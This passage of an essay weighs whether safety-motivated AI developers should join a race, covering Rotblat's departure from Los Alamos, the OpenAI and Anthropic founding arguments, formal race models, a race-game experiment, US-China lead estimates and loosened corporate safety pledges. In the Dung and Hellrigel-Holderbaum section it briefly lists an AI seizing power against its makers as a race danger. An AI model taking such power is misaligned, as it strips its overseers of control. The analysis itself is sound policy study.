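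Security officials threatened to arrest Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. He and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, according to his 1985 essay, excerpted by the Nuclear Museum. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. CERN Courier says that the circumstances of his departure were far more complicated than his later "moralistic account", but no less noble.

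*Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) reports Rotblat's explanation of why the other scientists stayed on the bomb project. Some were curious to see whether the theory would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the work should have stopped, but feared for their careers if they said so. Only the argument about Japan is a justification, and it appeals to a necessity unrelated to a German bomb. The project's purpose had changed, but nobody had asked its scientists to decide again whether they should build the weapon.

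Secrecy also removed one of the side effects that Glover's test depends on. A principled refusal can change colleagues' minds only if they know the reason for it, and Rotblat's colleagues thought he left because he was worried about his wife. They built the bomb without him. His influence came later, through his campaign against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

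### "Someone other than Google"

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and that December he and Musk launched OpenAI with several others.

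Altman's email asserts that the development of AI is inevitable and implies that Google would be a worse developer. It does not discuss whether a second well-funded laboratory would bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI's charter (2018) came closer to addressing this problem. It expressed concern that companies might race to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things a person can, without time for safety precautions. It promised that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

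The promise gives OpenAI a reason to stop only if it judges a rival trustworthy. A company whose founders started it because they distrusted the alternatives will rarely do that. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, describes the promise in passing as mostly unrealistic.

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. In a March 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said they had not felt that OpenAI's leaders were taking the dangers of AI seriously. Anthropic is the clearest example of a *safety-motivated developer*, a company that says it builds AI in order to reduce AI's dangers. Its essay "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) argues that some dangers may appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need access to *frontier* models, the most capable ones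 at a given time.

"Core Views" also acknowledges that research done for safety could speed up dangerous technology, and says that Anthropic tries to avoid this, for example by not publishing most of its work on making models more capable. It argues that the remaining effect is worth accepting, because researchers who stayed far behind the frontier would learn too little and too late. This argument is more honest than the one in Altman's email, but it is harder to establish, since it requires an estimate of how much the company speeds up development and how much danger it removes.

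### A race to the top is not a race to win

Amodei hopes that Anthropic will also make its rivals safer, through what he calls a "race to the top". He means that Anthropic will show a safer practice is workable, and rivals will copy it because it attracts staff, customers or good publicity. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, denies that the phrase means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few of these conversations.

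The claim that the safest company must win differs from the argument for a race to the top. If the first company to build very powerful AI will alone decide how the world uses it, a safety-motivated developer has to finish first and can treat almost any delay as dangerous. In a race to the top, the developer only has to be close enough to the lead for others to notice. Amodei says that this approach works even for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

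Suppose three careless companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3 per cent. A fourth company then enters with a risk of only 2 per cent. George would have kept a worse chemist out of the laboratory, but the new company doesn't remove any of its rivals, so the total risk rises to about 16 per cent. Its entry can reduce the total only if the others become safer too. If its example leads each rival to cut its own risk from 5 to 4 per cent, the total falls to about 13.3 per cent.

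There is some evidence that AI companies follow a competitor's example on safety. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei pointed out that in 2023 Anthropic was the first company to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter precautions as models become more dangerous, and that others followed within months. But the British government also asked companies for safety policies before its international summit that autumn, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on them.

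Companies may also copy only the practices that require little sacrifice. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed the first release of its Claude model by about six months, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the delay, and the race began anyway.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's success pulls other companies towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks that even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate, so rivals who matched them would still be dangerous. In the example above, a company that thinks its risk is 2 per cent might really have a risk of 5 per cent. The combined risk from the four companies would then be about 19 per cent, or 16 per cent if the company's influence still brought the other three down to 4 per cent each.

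### Would someone else build it?

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. Karpf replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because laws and market incentives shape what companies build. He adds that Anthropic is winning the present race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This gives outsiders a reason to check Amodei's forecasts independently, though it doesn't refute his argument.

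The two of them agree on more than the word "inevitable" suggests. In his essay, Amodei calls on companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI, which makes sense only if they can. The claim that AI is inevitable is most plausible if a single company stops alone, and much less plausible if all the leading companies stop, since few others have shown that they can advance the frontier as fast. If each company cites the others as proof that AI is coming anyway, together they produce the result that each treats as beyond its control.

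If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its nearest replacements would be OpenAI and Google, which are also American. The fear of an authoritarian lead may be a good reason for the United States to keep building AI, but it is a much weaker reason for one more American company to do so. To justify its own part in building AI, Anthropic has to show that it is significantly more careful than its American rivals. Saunders believes that some Western laboratories would be more responsible than others, but he calls the size of the difference uncertain and warns that it could change. He fears an authoritarian state with dangerous AI, but he fears more that both sides will escalate and cut corners.

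Another reason for caution is that each time the founders of these companies acted on the argument, they added a competitor and the older ones stayed. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. Musk, who had received Altman's email, founded xAI in 2023 after falling out with OpenAI. Each founder may have been right about the company they distrusted.

### What the extra speed costs

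In *Part 2*, Amodei concedes "a real tension" in Anthropic's strategy. A leading company can pull its rivals harder towards better practices, but it also speeds up the field. Even leaving aside races in which several developers speed up to forestall one another, a single entrant needs a reason to think that the speed it adds is harmless or that any harm is outweighed by the benefits.

Amodei offers a partial defence in his September essay. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently in the world or significantly deceive people, so researchers would have learned little about later dangers by studying them. He says current models are a "gold mine" of insight, so extra time is now valuable. If he is right, any time lost because Anthropic sped up AI development in its early years would have produced less safety research than the same amount of time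 would now.

But legislators and the public, as well as researchers, could have used an extra year before the dangerous models arrived, and Amodei himself wants to leave room for public deliberation. Moving fast early on means dangerous models arrive sooner, and a company can't count on regaining that time later by persuading its competitors to slow down.

Anthropic's defenders can reasonably answer that one company has little effect on the pace of AI, since chips, money and ideas were all pouring into the field. That makes the harm smaller, but Glover's example of the bandits shows why it isn't zero. Being a small part of the industry would also limit the good the company did, so defenders who say it was too small to hasten AI much need to explain how it was large enough to make the industry much safer.

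### Endangering everyone

Some critics on the forum LessWrong object to these calculations because they think building something with a substantial chance of killing everyone is wrong whoever does it. In their analogy, if several people are planning to murder Bob, you still may not try to murder him yourself by a method slightly less likely to succeed. They also doubt that stopping would be futile, because a company that gave up billions of dollars for fear of causing human extinction would make many people take the danger more seriously.

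The murder comparison fits someone who joins a race and changes nothing else, but it fits less well if joining makes Bob safer. An undercover police officer who joins the plot to steer it towards failure does not wrong Bob, who would probably beg her to do it, as the prisoners begged Jim. A safety-motivated developer that really lowered everyone's chance of dying could make a similar case to the people it endangers. Unlike Jim, though, it has not heard from those people, and it made the estimate of their risk itself.

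Giving extra weight to harms one causes oneself, as discussed earlier, makes the disagreement more exact. In the example of the four companies, the newcomer's influence removed just under 3 percentage points of risk, and its own models added about 1.8. If both count equally, it should enter. If a risk it imposes counts twice as much as one it fails to prevent, the 1.8 points become 3.6 and it should stay out. Saunders suggests that benefits of perhaps ten times the harms could justify a risk to other people, provided that independent reviewers check the case. The newcomer falls far short of that standard, since its benefits are less than twice its harms. The founding arguments of OpenAI and Anthropic also fall short, because they included no figures that anyone could check.

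### Taking a job there

An employee's choice resembles George's more closely than a founder's does, because the company already exists and someone else will usually take the job if one candidate declines it. In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving the funder Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He did not think that Anthropic or any other company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and he took seriously the possibility that Anthropic was doing more harm than good. He went because he thought the work was important and that he could help.

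He is right to separate two questions that people often confuse. A company may do harm overall while one person's work there does good, just as a doctor can help the inmates of a prison that should not exist. Work on how a model treats people is also easier to defend than work that makes it more powerful. But the side effects Glover describes still count. A respected critic of AI companies who joins one makes it more respectable and leaves one fewer independent person to judge it. His freedom to speak openly, and to resign if he needs to, therefore matters as much as the job description.

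Saunders, who compares AI researchers with the physicists of the 1940s, thinks anyone in a race should write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop. These might include a lead large enough that they no longer need to hurry, or a rival that has become less dangerous. He also wants companies to keep checking how close their competitors are, so that they don't race against a threat they have only imagined. The scientists who stayed at Los Alamos after the German threat disappeared might have found it harder to stay if each had signed a list of such conditions on arrival.

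Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI cannot be built safely. Mowshowitz replies that he sees no explanation of how the company would find this out, or why it would then act on it. Rotblat's condition was much easier to check, because it depended on whether Germany had a large bomb project, and officers could go to Strasbourg to find out.

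## What happens when several developers race to forestall one another

Suppose two developers are trying to build the same powerful AI. Each thinks that its own version has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and that its rival's has a 40 per cent chance. The true chance is 30 per cent for both. If they race, haste adds 5 percentage points to the risk, and each has an even chance of finishing first.

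A developer that holds back expects its rival to finish alone, with a risk of 40 per cent. If it races, it expects to win half the time, with a risk of 25 per cent, and to lose half the time to a rival whose risk is now 45 per cent. The average is 35 per cent, so racing seems to cut the risk by five points. But the actual risk is 30 per cent if either developer builds alone and 35 per cent if both race, so two developers who reason this way raise the risk by five points while each believes it is lowering it.

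Racing looks worthwhile to a developer with an even chance of winning as long as haste adds less than half the difference it sees between itself and its rival. Here that difference is 20 points, so each developer would still race if haste added 9 points.

Suppose developer A is right, and the risk is 20 per cent if A builds alone and 40 per cent if B does. If B is certain to build, A's entry cuts the risk from 40 to 35 per cent. But if A is certain to build, B's entry raises it from 20 to 35 per cent, so B makes a terrible mistake by reasoning exactly as A does. Neither can tell from its own sincerity whether it is the safer developer, and each knows its own precautions far better than its rival's.

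### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model of such a race. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI works without a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures how much the team minds losing.

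Suppose everyone knows that the leader's skill exceeds the runner-up's by *d*. The runner-up can win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*, for an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore undercut the leader whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader must keep its safety level at or below *d*/*e* to stay ahead. If *d* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If *d* is 0.5 and *e* is unchanged, the leader can be completely safe.

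Armstrong and his colleagues found that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger. To their surprise, they also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. A plausible reason is that two teams that know they are nearly tied can be sure a small cut in safety would change the result, while a team that can't tell who is ahead has little idea whether it would.

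A race among several developers complicates Saunders's advice that companies should keep checking how close their competitors are. The Allies had a reason to relax when they learned in 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but a company that learns a rival is a week behind has a reason to cut corners.

### When the fear of catastrophe speeds up the race

A later model covers developers who race because they distrust each other's safety. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, imagines two players who can each deploy AGI first, and uses five variables:

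- *V*, the value of AGI that works as intended
- *π*, the chance that it does work as intended
- *D*, the loss that each player suffers if it doesn't
- *I*, the cost of building it
- *S*, the share of the value that goes to the second player

The player who deploys first expects (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*. The other expects *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*. A catastrophe would hit both alike, so the term (1 − *π*)*D* cancels when a player compares leading with following. If *S* is less than one half, leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*). This condition does not include *D*, so doubling the size of the catastrophe would not change either player's decision.

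If *V* = 200, *π* = 0.7, *D* = 1,000, *I* = 10 and *S* = 0 (the winner takes everything), the leader expects 140 − 300 − 10 = −170 and the follower expects −300. Both would do better if nobody deployed AGI, but each would rather lead than follow. Under these assumptions, they will race whenever AGI is worth more than about 14, but the leader benefits on balance from deploying it only if it is worth more than about 443. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A larger catastrophe widens the range because it raises only the upper figure.

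Tan then lets each player believe that its own system is safer, which he calls "benevolent preemption". This adds *D* × (*π* for oneself − *π* for the rival) to the advantage of going first. With the beliefs from the opening example, the addition is 1,000 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 200, or twenty times the cost of building AGI, so a player would rush to deploy it even if it had no commercial or military value. Because the addition grows with *D*, the developers who fear a catastrophe most have the strongest reason to hurry, as long as they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan attributes this reasoning to Amodei, Musk and Altman, although Amodei, as noted earlier, denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush to build safe AI first.

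One of Tan's remedies is a treaty to share the gains. With the figures above, the follower would need about 49 per cent of the prize before the players waited as long as their joint interest requires. But even with an equal split, a player who believes the rival's system is twice as likely to cause a catastrophe will still want to go first. The treaty might therefore restrain a greedy developer but not a benevolent one that mistrusts its rival.

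The cancellation also depends on the strong assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, which is the inevitability premise of the replacement argument. If waiting has some chance of preventing deployment altogether, the size of the catastrophe matters again. In the example without mistrust, waiting becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds 43 per cent. If *D* were 2,000 instead of 1,000, a 22 per cent chance would be enough.

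### Four ways a race can turn out

A joint pause is one possible result in a model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI dangers. The policy writer Aditya Sinha describes the model in The New Indian Express, and it is apparently the one in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). The game has one of four outcomes, depending on the gap in capability between two players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win.

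- *Safe Harmony*: both players pause.
- *Preemption*: both race.
- *Trust*: both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage.
- *Subversion*: the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it.

Inspections may be enough to stop a race if each developer would pause once it was sure the others would too, but they won't help if each would rather race whatever the others do.

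According to Sinha, the model implies that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as a greater loss, not when it gets fewer chips. The figures from Tan's example show how this could work. Suppose the leader has paused, so the laggard would create a new danger by sprinting. If the laggard counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, it expects to gain 140 − 30 − 10 = 100 by sprinting. If it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, it expects to lose 170 and does better to pause too.

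Sinha uses this result to criticize Amodei's September essay, which spends three paragraphs on restricting China's chips and one sentence on sharing information about AI incidents with Beijing. The criticism is fair as far as China's intentions are concerned. But a laggard with too few chips may be unable to overtake a paused leader even if it wants to, so restrictions could still give the leader more time.

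### The case for racing, and three objections

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the fullest case against joining a race. They first set out the best case for racing, then argue that it is not even in a country's own interest.

The case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, and that whoever controls it while others don't will have a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to dominate the world. It also assumes that it matters enormously who that is, because an authoritarian state could make its rule permanent, and that some other country is already racing or soon will be. Supporters can add that AGI would bring cures and economic growth, which are better sooner than later, and that safety researchers need very capable models, both to study and to help with the research. And if AI starts to speed up AI research, a small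 lead could quickly become a large one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the dispute as a game between two countries and say that only the ranking of the payoffs matters. The table gives the payoffs for one of the countries, A, and shows how they change as the objections are taken into account.

| Outcome | The case for racing | After the first objection | After the second objection |
|---|---|---|---|
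| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first column of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma, in which A does better by racing whatever the rival does.

The first objection is that a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit, which lowers the value of both countries racing from 2 to 1. An AI might seize power against its makers' wishes, the winner might misuse AGI, a losing country might start a war to stop the winner, a series of smaller disruptions might add up to a collapse, or people might gradually hand over control to AI systems that each do as they are told. Technical research on making AI obey its makers addresses only the first of these dangers. The others need laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build.

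Haste would also harm technical safety research. Much of this research consists of tests for detecting when a model has become too dangerous, and these are of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind. If a race doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next one replaces it. This is a good reply to the claim that safety research depends on frontier models, because one can accept the claim and still conclude that going slower is safer.

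The second objection is that winning may be worth less than supporters think, which lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. A country might need a very large lead to dominate the others, and such a lead is hard to build and keep. Companies can't currently stop a determined state from stealing their models, and a desperate rival might sabotage or bomb a data centre. If AI sped up its own development enough to create a huge lead, the chance of losing control of it would also rise, and no country would dominate the others if that happened.

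These two objections don't settle the matter by themselves. In the last column, racing and holding back are equally good for A if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, A scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A country unsure what its rival will do should therefore race.

The argument depends on the third objection, that a country can influence whether its rival races. Racing may convince the rival that it has to race too, while restraint leaves room for agreements with inspections and penalties. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. They think deterrence might gain time but warn that it could escalate to nuclear war, and they don't decide whether countries should use it.

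Suppose the rival will race with probability *q* if A holds back and *r* if A races. With the payoffs in the last column, A expects 3(1 − *q*) from holding back and 3 − 2*r* from racing. Holding back is therefore better only if A's racing would make the rival more than one and a half times as likely to race. If the rival has a 20 per cent chance of racing when A holds back, for example, A's racing must raise that chance above 30 per cent. If the rival is more than two-thirds likely to race even when A holds back, restraint can't be the better choice with these payoffs.

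The result would be different if a race between the two countries were worse for A than losing. The paper raises this possibility, since human extinction may be much worse than domination by an adversary. If a race were worth −1 to A instead of 1, A should hold back even if it were certain the rival would race. A benevolent actor has more reason than a purely self-interested government to rank the outcomes this way, because extinction would kill everyone, while domination might leave people some chance of recovering their freedom.

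Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI was under way in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many leading models for anyone to use. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Americans who call the race inevitable may help start one.

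### People playing the race for money

In the models, players calculate their interests correctly. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers play a race game online to find out what people do. They recruited 471 people, and 340 finished.

Each player played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The company that went furthest won 100 points, and companies that tied won 50 each. Players also earned points in every round.

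| Own choice | Points if the rival is safe | Points if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A player who won or tied could then lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

These rules made a little unsafe development very tempting. Suppose the game lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90 per cent. Two players who are always safe get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, he wins the race but runs a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, so his expected score is about 99 points. If both are unsafe in every round, each averages about 7 points.

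Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that players' attitudes to risk would affect how often they chose unsafe development. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers later added the version with a 10 per cent risk. Their regressions point to more unsafe play in that version, although a figure caption in the paper states the opposite.

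The clearest other pattern was that players tended to copy a rival's last move, much as in tit for tat. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe development to about 70 per cent. But some pairs may simply have been more reckless than others from the start. When the researchers allowed for this in a second analysis, their estimate of the rival's influence was less than half as large as in a comparable version of the first and narrowly missed statistical significance.

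The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe choices, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first choice. But after making an unsafe choice, players who were ahead were somewhat more likely than those behind to make another.

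The game is also a poor test of the fear that drives a safety-motivated developer. A player's unsafe choices endangered only his own winnings, so nobody could race to protect the public from a careless rival, and the researchers did not ask players whether they thought themselves safer than their opponents. Every player had a rival, so the study can't show how people would behave without one. The players were online volunteers who played for about nine rounds, while company boards have years to negotiate. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that one side's recklessness encourages the other's, but it doesn't show how strong this effect is among AI companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models followed more extreme policies than people did in the same game, so the results also depend on the kind of player.

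### How much of a lead slowing down would cost

A country deciding whether to slow down needs some idea of how much ground it would lose. Amodei's September essay limits a slowdown to the length of American companies' lead over Chinese ones, since a longer one would let projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who puts the lead at six to nine months and concludes that "every month counts". The usual fear is that Chinese companies would continue at their present speed while American ones slowed down.

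An analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies probably would too, because much of their speed comes from following the Americans. It estimates that Chinese models are about six or seven months behind the best American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow. They follow mainly through *distillation*, training a model on the output of a better one. They can also wait for training data to become cheaper, copy methods that others have shown to work, and hear about secrets or steal them.

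Leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as leading Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates from past experience that this should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. Using experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, it estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk's author thinks that all forms of following, taken together, shorten it by a little more.

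On this view, what the United States would lose by slowing down depends on how it does so. Limits on computing power, or on using AI to do AI research, would shrink American companies' lead but probably not erase it. If the companies instead kept building but held finished models back for another six months of testing, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and the American lead might stay the same or even grow. American companies would lose some revenue, though not all of it would go to Chinese companies.

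Suppose American companies are seven months ahead and work at half speed for a year, making six months of progress. Chinese companies would make 12 months of progress at full speed and end the year one month behind. At three-quarters of their present speed, they would end it four months behind. If the American companies worked at half speed for two years, Chinese companies would end up five months ahead at full speed, or one month behind at three-quarters speed. A seven-month lead is therefore enough for a year at half speed even if Chinese companies don't slow down, but the outcome of a longer slowdown depends on whether ChinaTalk is right about how much they rely on following American companies.

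The estimate doesn't quite establish that, because it covers only how far behind Chinese companies would be if they could not copy American models while American companies kept moving at their normal pace. It doesn't cover how fast Chinese companies would advance if the Americans stopped. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports a comparison with a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. But a water-skier depends entirely on the boat, and the same article says that much of the Chinese companies' progress is homegrown and that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. It puts the gap at three to six months and quotes an estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation. If the lead is only three months, American companies would lose it in a year at half speed unless Chinese companies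 slowed down as well.

ChinaTalk considers the objection that Chinese companies get more out of each chip. It answers that companies with more computing power can run more experiments and also benefit from Chinese discoveries. Ideas travel quickly. Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts* describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. The example supports the view that followers gain a great deal from leaders, and shows that a small team can do a lot once it knows something is possible.

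American companies are now trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the measures keep working, the American lead should grow, which would leave more room for a slowdown. But delaying the release of American models would do little to slow Chinese companies that no longer learned from them. An official therefore can't assume both that the American lead will grow and that an American slowdown will also slow China.

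Some Chinese companies may choose to stop copying anyway. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has forbidden its AI division to distil other companies' models. One reported reason was fear of the White House, and another was that copying can help a company catch up but makes it hard to take the lead.

All these estimates are about American companies as a group. If Anthropic stopped alone, Chinese companies would still have OpenAI and Google to follow. So the figures support regulation or a joint slowdown much better than they support restraint by one company.

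China might also choose to slow down, but it has given little sign of that. When Amodei proposed pacing frontier AI development, the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at Trivium, thinks Beijing takes the dangers seriously but doesn't accept that its own progress is the problem.

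A larger lead might not make Americans more willing to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that several people in Washington told her the United States should get further ahead before slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Without a figure fixed in advance, officials could treat a lead of 14 months as a reason to keep going, just as they now treat a lead of seven.

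## How AI developers have responded to less cautious rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their safety rules to account for less careful competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards it requires. Anthropic changed its responsible scaling policy in February 2026. Each company now has a *conditional commitment*, a promise of restraint that loosens or lapses if rivals do not match it.

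### Safety rules that depend on rivals

When OpenAI announced its new framework, it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

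Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was a focus of criticism at the time. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, presents "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well" as a quotation of OpenAI's rule, but it is a paraphrase that leaves out all the conditions.

The clause would fail as an appeal to reciprocity, because the safeguards protect people who might die in an attack planned with a model's help, and a rival's carelessness does not cancel their claim to protection. The condition about overall risk suggests a better argument, which is that a safeguard does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 100 would-be attackers a year. A rival then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and 90 of them switch to it. If OpenAI now drops its safeguards, only the other ten gain help they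 didn't already have. The clause leaves OpenAI to decide whether ten more attackers is a "meaningful" increase.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival would keep two companies that both adopted it from taking turns loosening their safeguards, because whichever was already less protective could not cite the other as an excuse. But a third company that had made no such promise could still lead both to loosen their safeguards almost to its own level.

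OpenAI may still change the clause, since it said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

Anthropic's 2023 policy promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping training would not have helped anyone. Anthropic promised instead to report publicly and regularly on the risks of its models, and to at least match its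 rivals' safety efforts.

This is the replacement argument applied to pausing. Others would plausibly carry on if Anthropic paused, but the claim that they would be more dangerous depends on Anthropic's own comparison of itself with its rivals.

Making a pause depend on having a lead can also prevent companies from ever pausing. Suppose three companies are a month apart, and each will pause only if it has a significant lead. None will pause, even if all three think their models are dangerous and would gladly stop if the others did. A promise to stop if the others stop would at least make a joint pause possible. Anthropic made such a pledge in June 2026, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article in the newsletter Tech Trenches. The article says Anthropic will never have to keep the pledge because one of its rivals will always refuse.

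Hobbes thought people could not cancel an agreement over a fault they knew about when they made it. Anthropic knew when it made its pledge in 2023 that it had rivals and that some might be careless, so Hobbes would have asked what had changed since then. Anthropic's best answer is that it had hoped governments would turn policies like its own into law, and they had mostly not done so. That is a real change, but the people the pledge protected were not responsible for it.

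Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Time that the change was understandable but a bad sign about the world's readiness for dangerous AI. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment that raises alarm.

### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025 Wired published a leaked memo in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without this money.

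Anthropic had argued against building large AI data centres in the Gulf because they could give authoritarian governments control over computing power. Amodei still held that view, but other companies were willing to build there, and OpenAI had announced a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi that May. He wrote that Anthropic had failed to prevent this across the industry and now had to make up some of the disadvantage in a less objectionable way.

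The memo's argument is close to a plea of necessity, but necessity requires that no milder option would work, and "substantially harder" means only that Gulf money would be an advantage. Anthropic had other sources of money. Three American firms led the $13 billion round it closed that September, in which Qatar's state investment fund also took part. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's first public share sale raised $81 billion in November 2026. Amodei's memo did not show that Anthropic needed Gulf investors to keep up in 2025, although neither figure proves that it could have done so without them.

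Taking the money was mildly harsh at most. Amodei's distinction between selling shares and handing over data centres is reasonable, because a minority shareholder does not control the company's chips. He also foresaw the main danger, that investors who might put in more money later gain some influence over the company now. He planned to take what Anthropic could get without conditions and to refuse any demands. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has kept to that plan.

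### Political spending

In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political group that opposes candidates who want strict AI regulation, especially by individual states. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. By early 2026, it had raised about $125 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress.

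On 12 February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic said it did so because vast sums had gone to organisations opposing such safeguards, while few organised groups supported them.

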